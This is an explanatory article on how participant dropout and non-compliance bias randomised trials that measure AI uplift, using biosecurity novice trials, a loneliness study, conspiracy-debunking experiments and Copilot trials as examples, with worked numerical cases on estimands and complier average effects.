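# Participant attrition as a source of bias in human studies of AI uplift and impact

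## What is attrition, and how does it bias a randomised trial?

Attrition is the loss of outcome data because participants leave a study, miss measurements or do not finish their tasks after researchers have assigned them to a group. It affects most experiments on people that last longer than a few hours. It is a particular worry in uplift studies, a fairly new kind of experiment that measures how access to artificial intelligence (AI) changes what people can do. Governments and AI companies use the results to judge how useful or dangerous a system is, for instance whether a chatbot would help an untrained person produce a virus. Related trials test whether AI speeds up programmers, changes beliefs or makes people lonelier. In all of these, if the people who drop out of one group differ from those who drop out of the other, the study can show a benefit or harm that does not exist.

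### What an uplift study looks like

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest such trials so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone through five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group, or "arm", which had chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to the control arm, which had only the internet. Four people in the AI arm and five in the control arm completed the core sequence of tasks.

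Other uplift studies take place entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate on hard biology problems as novices with only the internet.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers who have run uplift studies, calls "uplift" a misnomer because some of the studies find that AI doesn't raise performance at all. Organisations also disagree about what the term covers. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to help for bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model. The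 human studies all compare people with AI to people without it, and attrition can bias that comparison.

### What random assignment guarantees, and for whom

Each novice in the laboratory trial has a result she would get with a chatbot and a result she would get without one. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes, and the effect of AI on her is the difference between them. Nobody can observe that difference, because she goes through the trial only once, in one arm.

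Random assignment solves this problem for groups, though not for individuals. A coin flip does not depend on talent, patience or how much someone likes chatbots, so each arm starts as a random sample of everyone who enrolled. The control arm's average therefore estimates what the AI arm would have averaged without AI. The arms can still differ by chance, but the usual confidence intervals account for that.

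Randomisation's guarantee covers everyone assigned to an arm, and it holds at the moment of assignment. People don't leave at random. They leave after learning which arm they are in, and sometimes because of it, so those who remain in the AI arm may differ from those who remain in the control arm. Song (2026) notes in *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* that researchers are missing one of the two potential outcomes for each person who stays, and both for each person who leaves. Randomisation compensates for the single missing outcome but not for the loss of both. Comparing everyone as assigned (intention-to-treat analysis) keeps the guarantee but requires an outcome for every person, while comparing only those who followed the study plan (per-protocol analysis) loses the guarantee.

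### Who counts as lost

Many people can leave a study without causing this problem. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether a conversation with a chatbot can talk people out of conspiracy theories. Its second experiment began with 2,082 survey records, of which 903 were in the final analysis. Of the missing records, 1,153 belong to people who stopped or were screened out before any treatment began, for example because they were on a phone or did not hold a conspiracy belief. Only the remaining 26 people count as attrition, because they started the treatment and then gave no final answer.

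Dropout before randomisation is a form of selection. It changes whom the result describes, which can be a serious limitation, but it leaves the arms comparable because nobody has been assigned to one yet. Dropout after randomisation can make the arms differ from each other. Good reporting gives the two counts separately. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) does this for its first experiment, in which 36 people dropped out before randomisation and 21 after it.

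AI trials are prone to both selection and attrition. The laboratory trial excluded anyone who refused randomisation, so people unwilling to risk eight weeks without a chatbot would never have entered it. A trial by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, randomised programming tasks. Some developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI (selection), and some left tasks unfinished after those tasks were assigned to be done without AI (attrition). Participants who stay to the end but ignore their assignment, for example by using a chatbot in the control arm, are non-compliant. This is a different problem from attrition because their outcomes are still recorded.

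Attrition is *differential* when the arms lose people at different rates. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or, in the control arm, one day. The closing survey was completed by 85.9% of the two-week arm and 74.3% of the one-day arm. Attrition is *selective* when those who leave would have had different outcomes from those who stay. Researchers can check for differential attrition by counting how many people remain in each arm. Selective attrition is much harder to check because the outcomes of those who left are missing.

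### The arithmetic of the bias

The average of a whole arm is a weighted mix of its stayers and its leavers. Rearranging that mix gives

mean of all = mean of stayers − share lost × (mean of stayers − mean of leavers).

So if a researcher reports the stayers' mean as the arm's mean, the error is the last term, the share of participants who left times the gap between the stayers' and leavers' means. The reported mean is too high if the leavers would have done worse than the stayers, and too low if they would have done better. The error is small if few people leave or if the leavers would have done about as well as the stayers.

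A trial reports a difference between two arms, and each arm carries its own error. Subtracting one mean from the other subtracts the errors too:

bias in the effect = error in the AI arm − error in the control arm.

A hypothetical trial shows how attrition can bias a result. Each arm has 100 novices, of whom 50 are able and succeed 60% of the time, and 50 are weak and succeed 20% of the time. AI doesn't change anyone's chance of success, so with full data both arms would have a 40% success rate. But weak novices tend to give up, and having a chatbot to talk to keeps more of them in the trial. The control arm loses 30 weak novices and the AI arm loses 10.

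| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate if everyone had stayed | 40% | 40% |
| Weak novices who leave | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Success rate among stayers | 34 of 70 (48.6%) | 38 of 90 (42.2%) |
| Success rate the leavers would have had | 20% | 20% |
| Error: share lost × gap | 0.30 × 28.6 = 8.6 points | 0.10 × 22.2 = 2.2 points |

Among participants who stayed, AI appears to lower success by about 6 points, although its true effect is zero. This happens because AI kept weak novices in the trial, where their failures counted, while most of the weak novices in the control arm dropped out and their failures went uncounted. This is a concern in a biosecurity trial because the same bias could make real assistance to novices look smaller or disappear from the results.

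If the AI arm in this example instead loses the 30 and the control arm the 10, AI appears to help by the same 6 points. The direction of the bias depends on who left, so it can't be inferred from the retention figures alone.

Attrition can bias a trial even when both arms lose the same number of people. Suppose each arm loses 20, but the control arm loses weak participants and the AI arm loses able ones, perhaps because able people find the chatbot tedious. The participants who remain now show 45% in the control arm and 35% in the AI arm, so the AI falsely appears to lower the result by 10 points. Conversely, a trial could lose 40% of one arm and 5% of the other and still give the right answer, provided those who left resembled those who stayed.

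The errors can also cancel. If AI has no effect and both arms lose 30 weak novices, both show 48.6%, so the difference is correctly zero even though both levels are too high. But the errors only partly cancel if AI raises weak novices from 20% to 40% and does nothing for able ones. The true effect across everyone enrolled is then 10 points, but after each arm loses 30 weak novices, the results are 54.3% with AI and 48.6% without, a difference of 5.7 points. That is the correct effect for the people who stayed, but it understates the effect for everyone enrolled because weak novices make up a smaller share of those who stayed. *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra, 2026) distinguishes the effect for respondents from the effect for the whole study population, and estimating each requires its own assumptions.

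### Three classes of missing data

Whether researchers can correct the bias depends on why the data are missing. Statisticians divide missing data into three classes with misleading names.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* when leaving has nothing to do with how people would have done, as when a participant moves away because her landlord sells the flat. The difference between the two arms' averages among those who stayed is then still unbiased, and the only drawback is a smaller sample. Two members of the laboratory trial's AI arm withdrew within 48 hours without having used the chatbots. Their outcomes may be missing completely at random, but they could have left for any reason.

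*Missing at random* is a weaker condition. It allows leavers to differ from stayers overall, and requires only that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with missing outcomes do not differ from the rest. In Song's version, among people in the same arm with the same recorded characteristics, whether a person stays does not help predict either potential outcome.

Outcomes are *missing not at random* when leavers differ even from stayers who look the same on paper.

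The invented trial can fall into either of the last two classes, depending on what the researchers recorded. Suppose they gave everyone an aptitude test on the first day. They can then see that the control arm lost 30 weak novices, and that 4 of the 20 weak novices who stayed (20%) succeeded. Assuming the same rate for those who left brings the arm's success rate back to 40% and removes the bias. Without the test, the same people's outcomes are missing not at random, and the data don't show how to correct for them. Even with the test, the correction fails if the weak novices who left were the ones whose cell cultures had just died.

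Missing at random is always partly an assumption, because testing it fully would require the missing outcomes. Zhao and colleagues, who lost a fifth of their participants before the closing survey, rely on it for their main analysis. The assumption may well be reasonable there, but the people who stopped answering a survey about loneliness could have been lonelier, or less lonely, than one would expect from their recorded characteristics, and there is no way to tell which from the survey.

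### Why people leave AI trials

Some reasons for quitting, such as illness, boredom or a better job, are the same in every arm. Others come from the treatment itself, and these tend to make more people quit one arm than another.

AI trials have no equivalent of a placebo, as the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out, so control participants know from the start that they have missed out. Their disappointment may grow with time. In the laboratory trial, control participants' belief that chatbots would have helped them rose between week 2 and week 8, while AI-arm participants' belief that chatbots were helping them fell. If the most disappointed participants leave, the control arm loses its AI enthusiasts, who may differ in skill from everyone else. Money can outweigh the disappointment, though. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, more participants stayed in the arm that had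 to do without AI for longer, probably because full compliance earned a bonus of $80 there and $5.71 in the control arm.

AI sessions can also be longer or more tiring than the control task, and they can fail technically. Costello and colleagues' second experiment gives some idea of both problems. Attrition was 5.08% among people who had a full conversation with the debunking chatbot, 0.82% among those who read a single message from it, and 2.40% among controls who chatted with an AI about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. Eight of the 26 dropouts received no AI message because of a technical failure. The controls also used AI, so these failures affected both conversation arms, but in a trial with an internet-only control arm, such failures could occur only in the AI arm.

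Without the people whose first call failed, the rates become 3.72%, 0.83% and 0.98%. This is evidence against the idea that length alone drives people away, since the cats-and-dogs conversation also ran over several turns and lost hardly anyone. Perhaps some people dislike having a cherished belief argued with. If so, the people who left are probably the ones whose minds would not have changed, and measuring only those who stayed makes the chatbot look more persuasive than it is. This interpretation rests on 13 people, and the possible bias is small. If those who left would not have moved at all and those who stayed moved by about a dozen points, losing 5% of the arm would distort its average by less than one point.

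In the invented trial, people drop out because failing discourages them. Failure was also common in the laboratory trial, where nine of 153 people completed the core sequence. Participants with chatbots started more of the tasks and reached almost every intermediate step in greater numbers, which might have given them more reason to keep coming. However, frustration ratings were similar in the two arms and fell over the eight weeks. Attrition could also bias these ratings, because only people still working on a task filled them in. The two arms lost nearly equal numbers of participants, so if discouragement led people to drop out, it did not create a large difference in the number lost from each arm.

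Control participants in AI studies can also easily get AI elsewhere. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with a drug trial, where control participants are "probably not going to be able to acquire" the drug on their own. A control participant who secretly uses a chatbot and stays in the study is non-compliant, while one who leaves because the study seems silly when she has a chatbot on her phone counts as attrition. Easy access to AI can lead to either, and a rule that excludes participants who admit to cheating turns non-compliance into attrition.

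### Why the bias is hard to see

A table that includes only the participants who stayed looks complete because every row has an outcome. A reader who sees "34 of 70" and "38 of 90" has no reason to suspect that anyone is missing unless the paper also reports that each arm began with 100 participants. Researchers may also have to check for missing participants, because statistical software often drops rows without an outcome by default.

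A larger sample doesn't remove this bias and can make the result more misleading, because confidence intervals account only for chance variation. With 70 and 90 stayers, the false harm of 6 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −22 to +9, so a sensible reader wouldn't conclude much from it. If the same trial had ten times as many people and lost the same shares, the interval would narrow to about −11 to −1, which excludes the true effect of zero.

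Attrition sometimes creates an imbalance that researchers can detect in baseline data. In the example, weak novices make up 29% of the remaining control arm and 44% of the remaining AI arm, and researchers could detect this difference using aptitude scores from the first day. Tests for such imbalances exist, but Ghanem and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on how to run them.

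## Which effect should a study report when people leave?

How much dropout biases a trial depends on which effect the trial is meant to measure, and there are several possibilities when people leave. Suppose a novice joins an eight-week laboratory course with a chatbot to help her and stops attending after week 4. Researchers could estimate how skilled she is in week 8 despite leaving, how skilled she would have been if she had stayed, or only whether she finished. AI can change one of these outcomes without changing the others.

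Drug regulators faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Their standard guidance is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules for trials. Under this guidance, researchers should define an *estimand*, a precise description of the effect they want to know, before they design the trial. The definition covers the people, the treatments, the outcome and how to summarise it across a group, such as by a difference in success rates. It must also cover how researchers will account for people who stop treatment or switch to another.

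### Five ways to treat someone who quits

ICH uses the term *intercurrent event* for anything that happens after treatment starts and either changes what a measurement means or prevents it from existing, such as stopping a drug early or dying. In an uplift study, a novice who stops going to the laboratory has had an intercurrent event. If she also refuses to come back for the final test, the study has missing data as well. The guidance distinguishes the two because researchers should always try to prevent missing data, whereas people also quit treatments in ordinary life, so quitting may be part of the effect the trial is meant to measure.

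There are five strategies for dealing with an intercurrent event. Kahan, Hindley and colleagues (2024), in *The estimands framework*, illustrate them with a participant who scores 3 after one month, stops treatment, and scores 5 after two months. The participant would have scored 9 at two months if treatment had continued. The same numbers could be the novice's marks on a practical test in weeks 4 and 8.

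| Strategy | Question about the laboratory course | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How skilled are people in week 8 if they had access to AI, whether or not they kept coming? | 5 |
| Hypothetical | How skilled would people be in week 8 if nobody quit? | 9, which researchers have to estimate |
| Composite | How well do people do if quitting counts as the worst result? | 0 |
| While on treatment | How skilled were people at their last test before they quit or finished? | 3 |
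| Principal stratum | How much does AI help the people who would finish the course with or without it? | None, because she is not one of them |

The treatment policy strategy counts quitting as part of what happens when people get access to AI. Kahan and colleagues point out that its estimate describes routine use only if people would also quit in routine use. Much of the dispute about quitters depends on whether they would.

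Under the hypothetical strategy, researchers have to say what would have kept the novice in the laboratory. Kahan and colleagues give the example of patients who stop an asthma drug because of headaches. A painkiller or a lower dose might keep them on the drug, but the two could lead to different results. Similarly, the novice might have stayed for higher pay or because she was more motivated, and she might have learned less if she stayed for the money.

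A composite outcome mixes skill with persistence, and the zero is a choice. Giving quitters a different score would define a different effect.

The while-on-treatment strategy can mislead when participants in one arm stay longer. Skill grows with practice, so if a chatbot keeps people in the laboratory for two extra weeks, their last scores will be higher even if the chatbot has taught them nothing. The strategy makes more sense for an outcome such as frustration, where researchers may only want to know how people felt while they were working.

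A principal stratum is a group of people defined by what they would do in each arm of a trial. Nobody can identify its members with certainty, because each participant is in only one arm.

If no outcomes are missing, a randomised trial can estimate the treatment policy, composite and while-on-treatment effects with few further assumptions. According to Kahan and colleagues, the hypothetical and principal stratum effects need stronger assumptions, which researchers cannot verify from the trial's own data. This is a difficulty for AI safety, because questions about determined wrongdoers tend to concern these two effects.

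### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

Many papers don't mention estimands. Instead, they report whether the analysis compared all participants in their assigned groups (intention-to-treat) or only those who followed the study plan (per-protocol), for instance by attending 90% of sessions.

Per-protocol analysis has an obvious appeal. If the question is what people can learn with a chatbot, it seems odd to include someone who came for four days. But the people who remain in the two arms may be different kinds of people. Take the invented trial of the previous section, in which AI's only effect was to keep 20 more weak novices from quitting, and assume that everyone who would stay without AI would also stay with it. Each arm then began with

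- 70 people who would stay in either arm,
- 20 weak novices who would stay only if they had AI,
- 10 weak novices who would quit in either arm.

The 70 stay in the control arm, while both the 70 and the 20 stay in the AI arm. Among the 70, success is 48.6% in both arms, so a comparison restricted to them would correctly show no effect. The per-protocol comparison made AI look harmful by 6 points because it compares 90 people with 70, and randomisation did not create those two groups. The researcher can't fix this by removing the 20, because they look like the other weak novices in the AI arm.

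The 2019 addendum extends ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2024), first issued in 1998. The original guideline already warned that the bias in a per-protocol analysis "may be severe", since whether people follow the plan may depend on both their treatment and their outcome. The addendum is more critical, stating that a per-protocol analysis does not estimate the effect in any principal stratum and that researchers may not always be able to find a relevant estimand for it to match. Hong and colleagues, who ran the large laboratory trial, say their per-protocol analysis estimates the effect "under ideal adherence conditions". Researchers usually want to know that effect, but the analysis estimates it only if the people who met the attendance rule were comparable across the arms.

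Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem, but according to ICH's older guideline, it calls for complete follow-up of all randomised participants. A paper that drops the people without a final score and compares the rest "as assigned" has compared only the people in each arm who stayed, whatever the analysis is called.

A study can still measure the outcomes of people who stop the treatment. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010), a report requested by the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes treatment dropouts, who stop the treatment, from analysis dropouts, whose outcomes aren't measured. Some trials have rules that turn the first group into the second, because the sponsor sees no need to measure people who have left the protocol. The report recommends that sponsors keep recording key outcomes for people who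 stop, unless there is a compelling cost-benefit case against it. A novice who gave up the course in week 4 might well come back in week 8 for a paid two-hour test. The intention-to-treat analysis would then include her actual score instead of an estimate.

### Should quitters count as failures?

Uplift studies can also get an outcome for everyone by choosing one that is known even for people who quit, such as whether a participant finished the task within the study. If a novice leaves in week 4 and never returns, researchers know she did not finish without having to follow up with her.

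Hong and colleagues counted leavers as non-completers and called this a treatment policy strategy. That label is correct if the outcome is only completion during the eight weeks. If the result is read as a measure of what people can do, the same rule is a composite strategy, because it scores leavers as zero without measuring their ability.

There is a good case for counting people who quit as failures. ICH accepts that when an outcome is already defined as success or failure, stopping a drug because of its toxicity can be "another mode of failure". Counting quitters this way also keeps every randomised person in the comparison. And helping people persist may be part of AI's effect. Laboratory work is discouraging for beginners, and if a chatbot helps stuck novices continue when they would otherwise have quit, more of them finish. An analysis of only those who stayed would miss this benefit,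 or even count it against AI, as the invented trial shows.

Medical researchers have long used this rule, and it has caused them trouble. In many HIV trials, a patient counts as a failure if she dies, switches away from the study drug before week 48, misses the week-48 visit, or still has too much virus in her blood. The National Research Council objects that this gives very different events equal weight. It also describes trials of trimethoprim-sulfa and pentamidine for a type of pneumonia in people with HIV. Patients who couldn't tolerate trimethoprim-sulfa typically switched to pentamidine, and a traditional intention-to-treat analysis counted them as trimethoprim-sulfa failures. Almost all of them had failed to tolerate the drug, which the National Research Council considers an important finding that the combined outcome obscured. A doctor whose patient tolerates the drug well would learn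 little from that failure rate.

In a misuse assessment, the determined actor resembles the patient who tolerates the drug. Paid volunteers quit because term starts, because they find a better job, or because the wage isn't worth another afternoon of failed cell cultures. Someone who badly wants to make a pathogen would carry on through most of that, and would not have to stop after eight weeks. Kahan and colleagues support the treatment policy strategy on the condition that people would also quit outside the study, which looks doubtful here. A result that includes the effect of volunteers quitting may therefore understate what a determined person could do with AI.

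But the same count can also overstate it. In the invented trial, AI only keeps weak novices from quitting, whereas in the earlier variant AI teaches them enough to double their chance of success to 40%, and each arm loses 30 of them.

| | AI only keeps people working | AI only teaches weak novices |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, control arm | 34 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Finished, AI arm | 38 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
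| Stayed to the end, control arm | 70 | 70 |
| Stayed to the end, AI arm | 90 | 70 |
| Effect of AI if nobody quit | 0 points | 10 points |

The completion counts are identical, so both trials would correctly report that AI raised completion by 4 points. But for people who would have stayed with or without AI, it adds nothing in one trial and an average of 10 points in the other.

The retention figures distinguish the two cases in this example, so a study that counts quitters as failures should also publish how many people left each arm. ICH asks for this and for the timing of each event. Retention figures show whether persistence could explain the result, but they can't show how much the 30 novices who left each arm of the teaching trial would have gained if they had stayed.

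A compromise is to handle dropouts according to why they left. ICH allows researchers to use different strategies for different events, such as stopping a drug because of toxicity and stopping because it isn't working. An uplift study could count a novice as a failure if she left because she couldn't get her cells to grow, but estimate what a novice who left because her father fell ill would have achieved if she had been able to stay. This seems better than giving everyone who leaves a zero, but it depends on recording the reasons accurately. A discouraged volunteer may find it easier to write "too busy", and researchers in an unblinded trial might classify reasons differently in the two arms. Researchers would have to write the rules before the trial and have them applied by someone who doesn't know which participants had AI.

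### Offering AI and persisting with it

This dispute involves both the effect of *offering* AI to a group of people, some of whom will give up, and the effect of AI on those who *persist*. Neither is the true effect of AI in general, and which one matters depends on the decision being made.

For a **deployment decision**, such as whether a university should give every laboratory student a chatbot, the effect of offering the chatbot is usually the right one to report. Some students will abandon the chatbot or the course, and the university will pay for them too. The trial should therefore let people quit much as they would in real life. ICH warns that a trial becomes less representative if it tries to prevent intercurrent events, such as quitting, that would normally occur in practice. A bonus for coming to the final test avoids this problem and reduces missing data. A bonus for continuing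 to use the chatbot could make it look more useful than students would find it without the bonus.

A **productivity forecast** needs both effects, because the share of people who persist is likely to change. Suppose an AI tool saves 20% of working time for the 60% of programmers who keep using it, and nothing for the rest. Offering it saves 12% on average. If a later version keeps 90% of programmers, a forecaster might expect a saving of 18%. But that assumes the newcomers gain as much as the people who liked the tool from the start, and they may have given it up earlier because it did little for them. (Economists often estimate the 20% as a complier average effect, the effect on people who use AI if and only if a trial assigns them to it.)

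In a misuse assessment, the main concern is someone who persists, so the closest estimand is probably the hypothetical one, the effect if nobody had quit. The National Research Council has reservations about this estimand in medicine, where it reflects an "infeasible treatment policy" because some patients will never tolerate the drug. It makes more sense for misuse, since a person who sets out to build a weapon has already shown unusual motivation.

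The effect on people who would stay in a paid trial in either arm is a poor substitute. In the teaching trial, if the same kinds of people quit both arms, this effect is only the 5.7 points found earlier, but a weak novice motivated to carry on would gain 20 points.

The effect of offering AI is still relevant to a misuse assessment. Many more people may have a passing interest in causing harm than are determined to do it. If a chatbot keeps some of the less determined from giving up, more people will become capable of causing harm, even if the most determined gain nothing. An assessor would therefore want separate estimates of AI's effect on whether people persist and its effect on those who do.

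### When an error towards zero is dangerous

Intention-to-treat estimates are often closer to zero than the effect on people who take the treatment. Kahan and colleagues describe a trial of two ways to give patients fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Some patients never have the operation, because they become too ill or their problem resolves itself. The choice of method can't affect them, so including them pulls the estimated difference towards zero.

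In trials meant to show that a drug works, regulators usually welcome this dilution, because a positive result is more convincing when the drug has had to overcome it. ICH's older guideline recommends the full analysis set for these trials because it tends to avoid over-optimistic estimates. That set comes as close as is practical to including everyone randomised.

The same guideline makes an exception for trials that aim to show that two treatments are about equally good, or that a new one is not unacceptably worse. In these trials, dilution helps the company because it makes the groups look alike. ICH's addendum explains that once people stop their assigned treatment or take something else, results in the two groups can converge for reasons unrelated to how similar the original treatments were.

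A claim that an AI system is safe because it gives novices little help has the same form as a claim that two drugs are equivalent. The developer hopes to find little difference between the arms, so anything that shrinks the difference works in its favour. Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards if AI raises novices' success rate by 8 percentage points or more. It runs the teaching trial with 2,000 people in each arm and counts quitters as failures. The trial finds a gain of 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7, entirely below the threshold. Yet the average gain would be 10 points if nobody quit. The 4-point estimate would be a modest claim in an advertisement for AI tutoring, but it would be falsely reassuring as evidence that the system needs no further safeguards.

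Adding a per-protocol analysis wouldn't reliably expose the problem. ICH's older guideline advises researchers to plan both analyses and treats agreement between them as grounds for more confidence, although it adds that having to exclude many people casts doubt on the trial. In this example, the per-protocol estimate of 5.7 points roughly agrees with the 4 points from the full comparison, and both are below the threshold. An assessor also can't assume that per-protocol estimates are too high, because in the trial where AI only kept people working, the per-protocol estimate was 6 points too low.

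Errors in the other direction also do harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* links overestimates of AI's capabilities to hasty deployment and over-reliance, and underestimates to complacency and too little investment in safety. An employer deciding whether to rely on AI should therefore worry more about an inflated effect, while a biosecurity assessor should worry more about a diluted one.

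For equivalence trials, ICH suggests that researchers can define an estimand that directly addresses the events that make the arms converge. To support a claim of low uplift, researchers would estimate what the effect would have been if no one had quit, then check whether the upper end of its interval is below the level of concern. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, since a small trial can easily miss a large effect. The interval would also have to allow for what the quitters might have achieved, so it could be much wider than one around a simple count of completions.

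## What if participants stay but ignore their assignment?

A trial can underestimate the effect of AI even if every participant stays to the end. Some people in the AI arm hardly use the chatbot, and some in the control arm use one on their phones. This non-compliance narrows the difference in AI use between the arms, which usually shrinks the measured effect.

Suppose a chatbot raises anyone's chance of success from 30% to 40%. If everyone follows their assignment, the trial finds a gain of 10 percentage points. If a fifth of the AI arm ignore the chatbot, that arm's success rate falls to 38%. If a tenth of the control arm secretly use one, theirs rises to 31%. If both happen, the trial finds a gain of 7 points.

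Non-compliance can hide AI's harms as well as its benefits. If AI makes people learn less, control participants who use it will also learn less, and the difference between the arms will shrink. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the treatment was giving up AI, so the non-compliers in the treated arm were the people who kept using it.

### The complier average effect

Researchers can undo this dilution if they know how many people in each arm used AI and are willing to make some assumptions. The method comes from economics. Imbens and Angrist (1994) called the result a local average treatment effect, and it is also known as the complier average effect. It relies on sorting participants by what they would do in each arm:

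- **Compliers** use AI if assigned to the AI arm and go without it if assigned to the control arm.
- **Always-takers** use AI in either arm.
- **Never-takers** go without AI in either arm.
- **Defiers** use AI only if assigned to the control arm.

Researchers usually can't tell which type a particular person is. Someone who uses AI in the AI arm could be a complier or an always-taker. But randomisation gives both arms roughly the same mix of types, so researchers can work out the share of each type if there are no defiers. Suppose 80% of the AI arm and 10% of the control arm use AI. The 10% of controls who use it must be always-takers, and the 20% of the AI arm who don't use it must be never-takers. The remaining 70%, which equals the difference in AI use between the arms, are compliers.

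Assignment doesn't change whether always-takers and never-takers use AI. If it affects results only by changing AI use, it has no effect on them, and the whole difference between the arms comes from the compliers:

intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × effect on compliers.

Dividing both sides by the share of compliers gives

complier average effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (use in AI arm − use in control arm).

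With a 7-point difference, this is 7 ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 10 points. The calculation works even if the types differ in ability, as in this example:

| | Share of each arm | Success in control arm | Success in AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| Always-takers | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Never-takers | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Whole arm | 100% | 30% | 37% |

The 10-point estimate applies only to compliers. No never-taker uses AI in the trial and no always-taker goes without it, so the trial can't estimate AI's effect on either group. This matters for misuse assessments because always-takers, who would use a chatbot even after agreeing not to, may resemble determined wrongdoers more than compliers do.

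### How the assumptions can fail

The assumption that assignment affects the outcome only through use is called the exclusion restriction. *Semiparametric Inference of the Complier Average Causal Effect with Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2014) considers it reasonable in a double-blind drug trial, where patients don't know which treatment they have, but participants in AI trials do know. If disappointment at missing out makes everyone in the control arm try less hard and lowers their success rate by 2 points, the difference between the arms grows from 7 to 9 points. The formula then gives 12.9 points, although AI still adds 10. Controls who work harder to prove they can manage without AI would bias the estimate downward.

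The assumption also fails if always-takers use AI more heavily when they are allowed to. A control participant who secretly asks a free chatbot a few questions gets less help than she would from an hour with the best model, but the formula counts her as a user in both arms.

The formula also requires that one participant's assignment doesn't affect another's results. Some of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried about these spillovers, especially in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces where people share strategies. A control participant who learns a trick from a friend in the AI arm benefits from AI without using it, so even a perfect record of her AI use wouldn't reveal the spillover.

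Defiers are probably rarer. A defier might be someone who would ignore a chatbot if offered one but becomes curious when told to stay away. A few defiers would distort the estimate only slightly. In the example, usage of 80% in the AI arm and 10% in the control arm is also consistent with 75% compliers, 5% defiers, 5% always-takers and 15% never-takers. Compliers and always-takers would then make up the 80%, and always-takers and defiers the 10%.

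 If AI adds 10 points for compliers and 20 for defiers, the formula gives 9.3 points instead of 10.

### Why researchers shouldn't drop non-compliers

Excluding everyone who ignored their assignment is a form of per-protocol analysis and has the same weakness. Imbens (2014) explains in *Instrumental Variables* that economists start by presuming that people who choose a treatment differ from those who don't. In the table's example, removing the never-takers from the AI arm leaves 33 successes among 80 people (41.3%), and removing the always-takers from the control arm leaves 25 among 90 (27.8%). The gap of 13.5 points exceeds both the effect of offering AI (7 points) and the effect of AI on compliers (10 points).

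Excluding these people turns non-compliance into attrition. The AI arm loses a fifth of its members, all weak, and the control arm loses a tenth, all strong. Excluding only the controls who cheated, a remedy suggested in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, is also a mistake, because the same kind of people remain in the AI arm.

The complier formula avoids these exclusions, but it doesn't correct for missing outcomes. It divides the intention-to-treat effect by a number below 1, which enlarges any attrition bias in that effect. In the first section's invented trial, attrition made an AI that had no effect appear to lower success by 6 points. Dividing by 0.7 would increase that apparent drop to 9 points.

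People who don't comply may also be more likely to have missing outcomes. *Identification of complier and noncomplier average causal effects* (Nguyen, Carlson and Stuart, 2023) gives the example of a Baltimore trial that offered people aged 60 or older the chance to volunteer in elementary schools. One of the main outcomes was missing for 10.1% of those who volunteered a lot, 30.2% of those who volunteered less, and 26.3% of the control arm. Researchers can't simply adjust for this difference, because nobody knows which control participants would have volunteered a lot. Nguyen and colleagues show that even if compliance type and recorded characteristics fully explain who is missing, estimating the complier effect generally takes two more assumptions. One is about how missingness differs between compliance types or trial arms. The other, such as the exclusion restriction, makes it possible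 to separate compliers' outcomes from everyone else's.

### A coding assistant that many developers ignored

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three company trials of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types. Microsoft's trial began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers and offered Copilot to a random half of them by email. Only 8.5% of that half signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%, but the trial ended early, in April, because developers in the control arm were asking for access. Until then, only about 0.5% of the control arm had Copilot, so nearly all the non-compliance came from people who had been offered it and didn't use it.

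Accenture offered Copilot to 61.3% of 320 developers, gave them training and asked managers to encourage them. Uptake levelled off at just over 60%. The main outcome in both trials was the number of pull requests, which are pieces of code that a developer submits for review. These are the results from before the control arms gained general access, with standard errors in brackets:

| | Microsoft | Accenture |
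|---|---|---|
| Effect of being offered Copilot | +3.9% (3.8) | +9.4% (9.7) |
| Complier average effect | +22.2% (22.0) | +18.7% (19.0) |
| Average gap in use implied by the two estimates | 18 points | 50 points |

Microsoft's average gap is far below 42.5 points because most of its adopters signed up near the end. The complier estimates are much larger than the effects of the offer, but dividing by the gap enlarges the standard errors too. None of the four estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero.

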